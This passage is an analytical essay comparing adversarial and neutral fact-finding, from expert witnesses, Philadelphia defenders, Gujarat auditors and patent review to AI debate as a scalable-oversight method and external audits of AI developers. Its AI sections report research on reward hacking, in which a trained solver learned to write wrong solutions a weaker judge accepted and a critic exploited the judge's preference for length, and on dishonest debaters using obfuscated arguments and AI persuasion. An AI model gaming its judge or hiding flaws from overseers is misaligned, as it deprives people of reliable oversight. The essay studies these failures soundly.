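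In Vaccari's terms, discretion makes it easier to misstate the facts. But Vaccari's parties know that they are lying, and these experts may not have known. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that an expert comes to feel part of a team and, without noticing, gives more weight to evidence that fits his client's position. If that is right, penalties for lying will work less well on experts than on the students in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, who knew the correct answer and chose whether to give it. Experts may also fail to correct their own bias. In surveys described in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, evaluators recommended willpower and introspection as remedies for bias, but saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves.

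A court can reduce the distortion by relying on instruments with stricter scoring rules, though these may leave out something relevant that a good clinician would notice. It can also hear an expert from each side. Suppose an offender's fair score is 20, and each side's expert shifts it in that side's favor by 3 points on the subjective instrument and by 1 point on the stricter one. The midpoint of the two experts' scores is 20 on both instruments. If the defendant can't afford an expert, the judge sees only the prosecution's score, which is 23 on the subjective instrument and 21 on the stricter one, so discretion in scoring does the most harm when only one side has an expert.

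The midpoint between the two sides' scores is right only if both sides shift the score equally, and the experiment doesn't show whether they did. It had no comparison group of experts who believed a court had appointed them, so the whole gap could in principle have come from one side. It also left out lawyers' choice of expert, which probably widens the gap in real cases, and cross-examination, which might reduce the gap's effect. Murrie said in UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* that the adversarial process sometimes distorts the truth it should help reveal. His results support this for experts' opinions, but they don't show how often a judge who hears both opinions reaches the wrong decision.

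### Two ways of paying for a defence

Demougin and Deffains point out that whether a defendant can answer the prosecution's expert depends on his wealth, unless the public pays for his defence. In Philadelphia, the public paid for murder defences in two ways at the same time, and a clerk's log book determined which one applied to each defendant.

About 95 per cent of Philadelphia's murder defendants can't afford a lawyer. Since April 1993, the Defender Association of Philadelphia, a non-profit public defender's office, has represented every fifth such defendant. From 1994 to 2005, the years covered by *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012), judges appointed private lawyers for the others. The paper follows 3,157 defendants charged in those years, 480 of whom the clerk had assigned to the Defender Association.

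Lawyers and clients normally choose each other, so a lawyer with good results may have had good cases. Here a defendant's place in the log book had nothing to do with the strength of his case. The two groups were similar in age, race, neighbourhood and criminal record, and a test across 29 characteristics found no more difference than chance would produce. But prosecutors filed weapons charges against 83 per cent of the defendants assigned to private lawyers and 77 per cent of those assigned to the defenders. This difference could be chance or, because prosecutors decide on the charges after the assignment, an early effect of the lawyer.

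Many defendants later changed lawyers. Some found the money to hire their own, and the defenders had to give up cases in which their office had represented a witness or a co-defendant. By the formal arraignment, the defenders represented 59 per cent of the defendants first assigned to them and 16 per cent of the others. If these changes depended on how serious the case was, a comparison based on the later lawyer would again mix the lawyer's effect with the effect of the case's seriousness.

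Anderson and Heaton therefore compare defendants by their original assignment and then scale up the difference. Of the defendants assigned to private lawyers, 26.2% received a life sentence, compared with 19.5% of those assigned to the defenders. The assignment raised the share with a defender by only 44 percentage points. If it affected sentences only by changing the lawyer, the difference of 6.7 life sentences per 100 defendants came from about 44 of them. That implies a reduction of about 15 life sentences per 100 defendants whose lawyer depended on the log book. The last column of the table shows the effects after Anderson and Heaton also adjust for each defendant's background and charges.

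| Outcome | Assigned to private lawyers | Assigned to defenders | Estimated effect of having a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −3.7 points (not significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16.1 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21.3 points |

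The reduction in life sentences, 62 per cent in relative terms, is the most robust result. It also appears when Anderson and Heaton compare defendants within the same case, who faced the same police work and witnesses. In that comparison, the effect on time in prison shrinks to nine months and could be zero, although the sample is small. The effect on murder convictions is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Without the adjustments it is 5 percentage points and not statistically significant, and the adjusted figure is not significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. Death sentences were too rare, at 1.3 per cent of defendants, to support any conclusion.

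Pay is one plausible reason for the gap. An appointed lawyer received a flat $1,333 for preparation if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial. Each day in court then paid $200 or $400, depending on its length. Five long days in court paid as much as all the preparation, while an extra 100 hours spent finding witnesses added nothing to his pay. Lawyers in federal death penalty trials spent an average of 1,889 hours on each case. Anderson and Heaton calculate that two appointed lawyers in Philadelphia who spent that long on a case would have earned just over $2 an hour.

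The defenders were salaried, and two of them worked on each murder case from the start, with help from investigators. They could hire experts without asking a judge. An appointed lawyer needed a judge's permission to hire an expert and relied on judges' goodwill for future cases. The money came out of the courts' own budget, and several lawyers told Anderson and Heaton that judges preferred lawyers who kept cases moving. Judges, who were supposed to be neutral, therefore had reasons to weaken one of the advocates. None of the models that treat judges as passive accounts for this.

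The interviews also help to explain the guilty pleas. Defenders met their clients repeatedly and built enough trust to persuade some of them to accept a plea offer. One appointed lawyer, by contrast, thought time with clients was overrated and generally went along with clients who wanted a trial. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the defenders' clients more often pleaded guilty to lesser charges and so avoided the longest sentences. If so, much of the benefit came from bargaining with the prosecutor, so although the study is good evidence that advocates differ, it does little to show that better advocates bring more facts before a judge.

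The Philadelphia comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pay, since the defenders also had colleagues, experts and independence from the judges. A study of federal courts by Radha Iyengar, which Anderson and Heaton discuss, hints that pay matters. Appointed lawyers in those courts earn an hourly wage, and public defenders reduce sentences by 16 per cent, about half the 31 per cent that Anderson and Heaton find in Philadelphia. But the federal cases were much less serious, which could also explain the difference. The explanation for Philadelphia rests mainly on interviews with 20 judges and lawyers, and one of the two researchers had worked for the Defender Association until 2004. Anderson and Heaton also had no figures for what a defender's case costs, so they can't say which arrangement achieves more per dollar.

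Neither kind of lawyer earned a bonus for an acquittal. The appointed lawyers behaved much as an economist would predict from their fees, but the salaried defenders worked hard without the decision-based reward that motivates advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. Tirole's own qualification may explain this. An office whose lawyers work in pairs can see who has prepared a case, so it doesn't have to judge them by the verdict, whereas a court that pays a flat fee to a lawyer working alone can't see much of what he does.

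The clerk's rotation produced two groups of defendants who should have deserved the same sentences on average, but 26.2 per cent of one group and 19.5 per cent of the other received life sentences, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. At least one of those rates must be wrong, even though both groups had an advocate at public expense. The shorter sentences aren't necessarily the more accurate ones, because nobody knows independently which defendants were guilty of murder. The defenders may have saved people from sentences they didn't deserve, or won leniency for people who deserved worse.

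### Auditors who depend on the plants they inspect

People who argue for a neutral investigator usually assume that he is honest. The Indian state of Gujarat has relied on supposedly neutral auditors since 1996. Factories with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, whom they choose and pay themselves. The auditor visits three times and measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains.

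Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid more to auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'. The other factories kept the old system, and the engineers checked a sample of them near the end of the second year.

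| | Factory hires and pays the auditor | Auditor assigned, centrally paid and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of legal readings in audits over the engineers' checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the dust limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The clustering of the auditors' readings just below the limit suggests that they were inventing figures unlikely to attract attention. If factories had really been trying to stay just within the law, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too, but they did not. The reform removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance, though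 some auditors still reported implausibly many readings just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the researchers had assigned them to the factory than when the factory had hired them. The reform therefore changed how the same firms behaved, and didn't work only by attracting more honest people. Higher income can't explain the difference either, since a firm had its extra income whichever factory it was visiting.

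Low fees help to explain the false reports auditors filed before the reform. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a full set of measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The reform raised the fee to 45,000 rupees, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, more than the average fee increase of 21,000. An auditor who expected no checks would have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing the figures.

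Every factory in the reformed group got random assignment, central payment and checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects or show that central payment alone makes auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needs the others. A factory could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked his readings, and an auditor hired by the factory would still gain from a reputation for leniency even if his readings were checked. The bonus for accuracy probably helped too. When it began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the other group. But every auditor in the reform became eligible at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

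The reform also cut pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit. So more truthful reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefit at $7,300 per factory and the cost at $1,300, and warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

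In the economic models' terms, the auditor under the old system was closer to an advocate without an opponent than to a neutral investigator. His future work depended on pleasing one side, and nobody with the opposite interest had an auditor of their own. The residents downstream would have gained from exposing a false reading, so the adversarial remedy would have been to give them money to hire a rival auditor. The experiment doesn't show whether this would have worked better or worse than central payment and checks.

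The remedy that Duflo and colleagues tested works only for facts that someone can measure twice. An engineer can resample a chimney within weeks, but he can't repeat the bakery fire to see whether the valve fails. The remedy also depends on the engineers staying honest, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that over a longer period the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors they check.

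### One patent office, two procedures

A challenger can ask the US Patent and Trademark Office to reconsider a patent it has granted in two ways. In ex parte re-examination, the challenger submits earlier patents or publications that seem to undermine the patent. If they raise a substantial new question, an examiner takes over and deals almost entirely with the patent's owner. In inter partes review, which began in 2012, the challenger remains a party, and both sides submit evidence, question each other's experts and argue before a panel of administrative judges. The difference between the procedures resembles the contrast in the models between a neutral investigator and opposing advocates, while the office, the kind of evidence and most of the law stay the same.

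The office's published statistics show that an inter partes review that reaches a final decision is much more likely than a re-examination to end with the loss of every challenged claim. (A claim is one of the numbered statements that define what a patent covers.) This gap alone does not show that opposed parties expose more bad patents than an examiner does. Challengers choose which procedure to use, and because inter partes review costs them much more, they tend to save it for patents that could draw them into an expensive lawsuit. The office also begins a review only if the challenger has a reasonable chance of defeating at least one claim, and many disputes settle before the judges decide. In re-examination, owners often narrow a doubtful claim instead of losing it.

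Selection alone could produce a large gap in cancellation rates. Suppose challengers attack 50 bad patents and 50 good ones, and both procedures always reach the right answer. If the challengers send 40 of the bad patents and 10 of the good ones to inter partes review, the judges there will cancel 80 per cent. The examiners will see the other 10 bad patents and 40 good ones, and cancel 20 per cent. The adversarial procedure would then look four times as effective at removing bad patents.

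Randomly assigning patent challenges to the two procedures would solve the selection problem, but it wouldn't show which procedure was more accurate. A panel that cancels more patents may be catching more bad ones or wrongly cancelling more good ones. Researchers would need an independent check on which patents should have survived, like the one engineers in Gujarat provided by measuring the smoke again. The four offenders in the experiment by Murrie and colleagues had no agreed true score, and the Philadelphia court records can't be used to establish who committed murder. A field test of accuracy would therefore need disputes whose facts can be checked afterwards, but judges may need advocates least in those disputes.

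## Debate between AI systems

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. They are usually two copies of one model, and training rewards the copy that the judge believes. The reward is an adjustment to the model that makes the winning behaviour more likely in future. Because it depends only on the judge's decision, the copies are advocates in the economists' sense. Researchers can test these advocates on questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge doesn't.

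*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The contest is zero-sum. Developers need the debates only during training, after which the system can answer without an opponent.

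The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question to be tested by experiment. One of their examples, with small numbers, shows how the claim can hold. Suppose a system says there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. It must also say how many are below 500. If it gives the correct figure, 95, it is claiming 75 between 500 and 1,000, where there are only 73. Its opponent points to that half, and they divide it again. After about ten divisions a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

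With perfect play, debates like this let a judge with limited computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems requiring counts far too long for the judge to make. The same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose answers come with a short proof, by checking one system's answer directly. The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The debaters were programs that saw the whole image. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the right digit, and the other had to commit to a wrong one. The judge sided with the right digit 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent accuracy when it saw six random pixels. When the second debater could change its answer during the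 game, the judge's rate fell to 74.4 per cent.

### Why a neutral AI is no simple alternative

An inquisitorial court can appoint a magistrate and tell him to look for the truth. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that an AI system could do this job only if its training rewarded it for finding the truth, and that debate is supposed to solve the problem of how to do so. A developer could train a neutral system by asking people to grade its reports. But if the graders can't tell a true report from one that merely looks true, both get the same grade, and the system may learn to produce whichever is easier.

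Factory auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when engineers began to repeat their measurements. A grader with an equally good check on an AI system's answers could reward accuracy directly and wouldn't need a debate. Without one, the grader can still judge which of two debaters was more convincing. The grader will still make mistakes, so debate helps only if the opponent's objections make the true answer win more often.

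### Which arguments carry over from the courts

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters argued about a short story that the judge hadn't read. They could quote from it, and the software marked each genuine quotation. A debater could leave out an awkward passage but couldn't invent a helpful one, so the quotations were hard evidence. The software didn't verify the debaters' own claims about the story, so only the opponent's reply and the judge's good sense discouraged false ones.

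The argument for rival disclosure applies well to AI debate, because both debaters can know what there is to disclose. The bakery doesn't have the manufacturer's report on the cracked valve, but two copies of a model can work from the same documents, and each can point out what the other leaves out. Using identical models also removes the advantage in skill that a rich litigant has, as Michael and colleagues note. But a false answer may still be easier to defend than the true one, because it is simpler or closer to what the judge already believes.

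A sophisticated judge can learn from silence here too. In another game that Irving and colleagues describe, two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal that pixel, the judge can believe her, because Bob could have won by exposing a lie. The reliability of this inference depends on the debaters' skill. In 46 per cent of the mistaken verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence.

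The cost argument for two advocates applies less well to AI debate. A choice between two answers has no status quo, so evidence on both sides can't cancel an investigator's reward as it does in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. Irving and colleagues let a debater admit ignorance, and would reward one that successfully argues the question is too hard to settle. That outcome resembles a status quo, except that a debater can earn a reward for it. They also let the debaters choose their answers, or even give the same one, so that neither has to lie. Most experimenters have instead assigned the answers so that one side is wrong.

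### Flaws that neither debater can find

The method for counting primes works because the opponent knows which half of the count is wrong. Now suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain the obfuscated argument, the main theoretical obstacle to debate.

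Alice divides the possible factors of a number, up to its square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. If Bob challenges a range at random, nine times out of ten he picks one where Alice is right, and the debate continues on a true claim. If she divides the chosen range into ten twice more, he has one chance in a thousand of picking the range with the factor every time. The judge sees Bob fail to refute her and concludes that the number is prime.

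In 2020, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on counterintuitive physics questions. According to Michael and colleagues, dishonest debaters ended up, without planning to, making long arguments that both sides knew contained a mistake, but nobody could confidently locate it. Michael and colleagues didn't find this a serious problem in debates about short stories, perhaps because a quotation could settle many of the disagreements.

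*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In its debates, an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, so they can't save work by arguing only about the disputed step.

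### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, states the probability that it is right, without having to find a flaw in it. Alice first receives a small reward, which is larger on average when Bob gives her answer a higher probability. She then says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks her answer into smaller claims that together would establish it.

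Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim from the one he first gave, Alice gains the difference from Bob if she named the right direction and loses it to him if she didn't. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. In that last round, the person's judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

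In the prime-number example, Bob says that the number is almost certainly not prime, so Alice gets almost nothing at the start. He then says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and gives each range a 90 per cent chance of containing none. These figures are consistent. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, then measured against the truth she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so her average gain is zero. She could gain by pointing to the range that contains the factor, but she doesn't know which one it is.

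An honest Alice can still beat a stubborn Bob. Suppose her claim is true but he gives it a 20 per cent probability. She shows him smaller claims that support it. If he accepts them, he contradicts his own estimate and is penalized. If he doubts one, she repeats the process with that claim, until a person finds him wrong. The stakes rise with each round, so her final gain exceeds her earlier losses.

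Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover does well on average only by answering correctly, and that the estimator can enforce this against a dishonest prover with limited extra computation. The proof assumes that the person judges the final small claim correctly. The guarantee that an honest prover wins also requires a system that can correctly answer every smaller claim in its own argument.

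The honest prover's argument must also be stable, so that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If the chance of error in each part is at most ε, the chance that errors change the conclusion must be at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two thirds of all studies show that a drug works, and Alice claims that most do. Errors would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority. If each study has a 2 per cent chance of error, the chance that errors change the conclusion is therefore at most 8 per cent, and ρ is 4. Alice's argument about the ten ranges has a ρ of 10, because a 10 per cent doubt about each range is enough to defeat it.

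The protocol can't distinguish a flawed argument of this delicate kind from a sound one, so it rejects both. This makes it safe under its other assumptions, but it misses some true answers. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so a prover would need to find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as arguments become less stable. An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of levels into which the argument divides. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Detecting the smaller reward with the same relative precision raises the bound on Bob's computation by a factor of about 1,500. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each level, which is a problem because spreading an argument over many pieces of evidence is a natural way to make it stable.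 In the current version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues correct an error in their original theorem caused by how they had defined stability.

### Experiments up to 2024

The early experiments used stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a passage and showed them one or two turns of human-written argument about it. The arguments didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges learned more from skimming the passage than from the debaters, who also never had to defend themselves for long.

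Michael and colleagues therefore hid the story completely from the judge. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges on hard questions with two possible answers. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. A debater's score rose with the probability the judge finally assigned to their answer, so debaters had a decision-based reward.

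For comparison, other judges faced a consultancy, in which one person argued for one answer and replied to the judge's questions. The experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges started from about even odds and chose correctly in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds, an average of 2.7 compared with 4.0 for consultancies. In 52 per cent of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

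Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4, released in 2023, replaced the debaters. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and seldom answered its opponent's points. It was also so bad at deception that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent).

Khan and colleagues (2024) then used stronger models as debaters on stories hidden from the judge and found that debate helped weaker judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, where the judge could see the whole problem, and found smaller gains over consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the benefit in the story experiments came from retrieving evidence for the judge, which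 can't help if the judge already has it. In the economists' terms, the debaters improved disclosure more than the judge's use of the evidence.

### Contested claims and newer models

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on judges who already had opinions, unlike those in the story experiments. The study used 121 factual claims about COVID-19 and 68 judges, half of whom held mainstream views of the disease and half sceptical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and had reference sources to cite. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after 448 consultancies.

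Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges with mainstream views, who were right in 71 per cent of debates and 56 per cent of consultancies. They often began with the right answer, and a consultant arguing for the wrong one could talk them out of it. Among sceptical judges the gap was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. By design, about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy barely changed it.

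| Debaters | What they argued about | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy before consultancy | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | Hidden stories | About 50% | 84% | About 50% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Hidden stories | About 50% | 78% | About 50% | 80% |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
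| Claude Opus 4.5 (Carro and colleagues) | Science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

All the judges in the table were people. In the last row, the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. The final 9-point difference between the groups is therefore a more cautious measure of the benefit than the 19-point difference between their changes. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, wasn't statistically significant.

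Debate helped AI judges less reliably. After reading the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, which was close to statistical significance. The AI judges started with far more knowledge of the topics than the human judges, so debate had less to add. Carro and colleagues see the mixed results as a warning against replacing human judges with weaker AI models in high-stakes settings.

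Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debates, the same model also played a critic, who could agree or disagree. A weaker model acted as judge and decided whether the solution was right. The score in the next table averages the judge's performance on right solutions and on wrong ones, so a judge that accepted everything would do badly.

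| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score, debate compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 or +7.3 points, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
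| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, which tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Debate helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

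Almost all the benefit came from one independent criticism, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to the judge's score. The critic could say that the solution was right, and Elasky and colleagues describe it as closer to a verifier than an advocate. Their result is therefore better evidence for getting a second opinion than for assigning a critic to oppose the solution.

### When training rewards the winner

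In most of these experiments, the AI debaters were instructed to argue but received no reward for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on the judge's decisions. One copy solved a mathematics problem and another criticised the solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, they also trained a solver without a critic.

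Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure that AI researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's decisions stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without. The 2-point gain matters less than the longer period of reliability, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

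Kenton and colleagues also trained a solver by comparing its answers with the correct ones, and it reached 77.3 per cent. Rewarding correct answers directly still works better than a debate when someone can check them.

The critic also learned to cheat. In early trials its objections grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting the critic to 150 words. They expect that training on debate will usually teach systems to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players. A word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a complicated mistake, so the judge misses some of the information that debate should bring out.

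### Does persuasive skill favour the true side?

Training on the judge's decisions should make debaters more persuasive. This helps the judge only if the debater arguing for the truth benefits more than its opponent. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, show how persuasive a single AI system can already be. In their experiment, a person or an AI system tried by text to persuade members of the public of a position on British policy. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In a separate test, an AI system raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

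Information seems to explain much of the difference. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up.

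This is a problem for a judge who hears only one side. It is weaker evidence about debate, because the listeners heard no opponent and a position on policy has no agreed true side. Two copies of a model could both make 37 claims, so neither would gain from volume alone. But volume could still protect a liar if the honest debater has room to refute only three false claims. Refuting three claims out of 12 removes a quarter of the liar's case, while refuting three out of 37 leaves 34 unrefuted, and a judge who counts them may hardly notice the loss.

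Irving and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and proposed that a debater should lose if even one flaw is exposed. They also worried that human judges would find this rule unnatural and keep believing the debater's more convincing points. The word limits in Kenton and colleagues' experiment address a similar problem more crudely.

Direct evidence on debaters' skill is encouraging but limited. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled human debaters, judges' accuracy rose by 6 points in debates and fell by 6 in consultancies. This would make sense if having an opponent makes persuasive skill help the judge, but neither change was statistically significant. According to Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. But Carro and colleagues' own study found that when groups of similar judges discussed a case, those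 in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The reverse was true in more diverse groups.

### Consultancy is a lone advocate

A consultant is an advocate working alone, much like the auditor whom a Gujarat factory chose and paid. Economists instead compare two advocates with a neutral investigator. An experiment in which debate beats consultancy therefore shows the value of giving an advocate an opponent, but it doesn't test whether a neutral investigator would have done even better.

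Much of the result also depends on having the consultant argue for the false answer half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges were right about 84 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the true answer and 37 per cent of the time when it argued for the false one, which averages to about 60 per cent. If an adviser were right 80 per cent of the time, a judge who always believed it would do better than the 70 per cent that judges achieved with debate.

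Michael and colleagues chose the harsh comparison as a worst case for systems that have learned to please the people who grade them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that, in everyday use, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. They usually don't know how often the model is wrong, so they can't tell whether calling in an opponent is worth the trouble.

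The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic comes closer to the economists' investigator, because it could argue for whichever answer it found. But it was rewarded when the judge accepted that answer, so it had no incentive to report evidence against it. Experimenters could ask such a system to present the best evidence for every answer, then compare it with two debaters given the same number of words. They would still have to decide whether to reward the system for convincing the judge or for being correct, which would require known answers to the questions debate is meant to settle.

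## Opposing reviewers or neutral auditors for AI developers' claims

AI companies do much of the testing behind their claims about their own systems, such as the claim that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. Lawmakers and companies have begun to bring in outside reviewers, mostly as neutral investigators. Under a 2024 proposal, one group of outside experts would instead argue that the system is dangerous.

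### The neutral designs

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. From 2028, large developers of the most capable models must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer pays the auditor but can't make any payment depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The public sees only a "high-level summary", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

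The law requires each developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit as a check that companies comply with their own standards. The audit doesn't directly assess whether a system is safe, so on that description a company that faithfully follows a weak plan could pass.

The law may also change before the first audit. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that would override much state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since opposed broad federal override, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. DLA Piper (2026) describes another federal draft, under which the government would license auditing organisations but developers would still hire them.

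On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who reports to a committee of the company's board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Presumably each company will choose and pay its own reviewer and negotiate what the reviewer may see.

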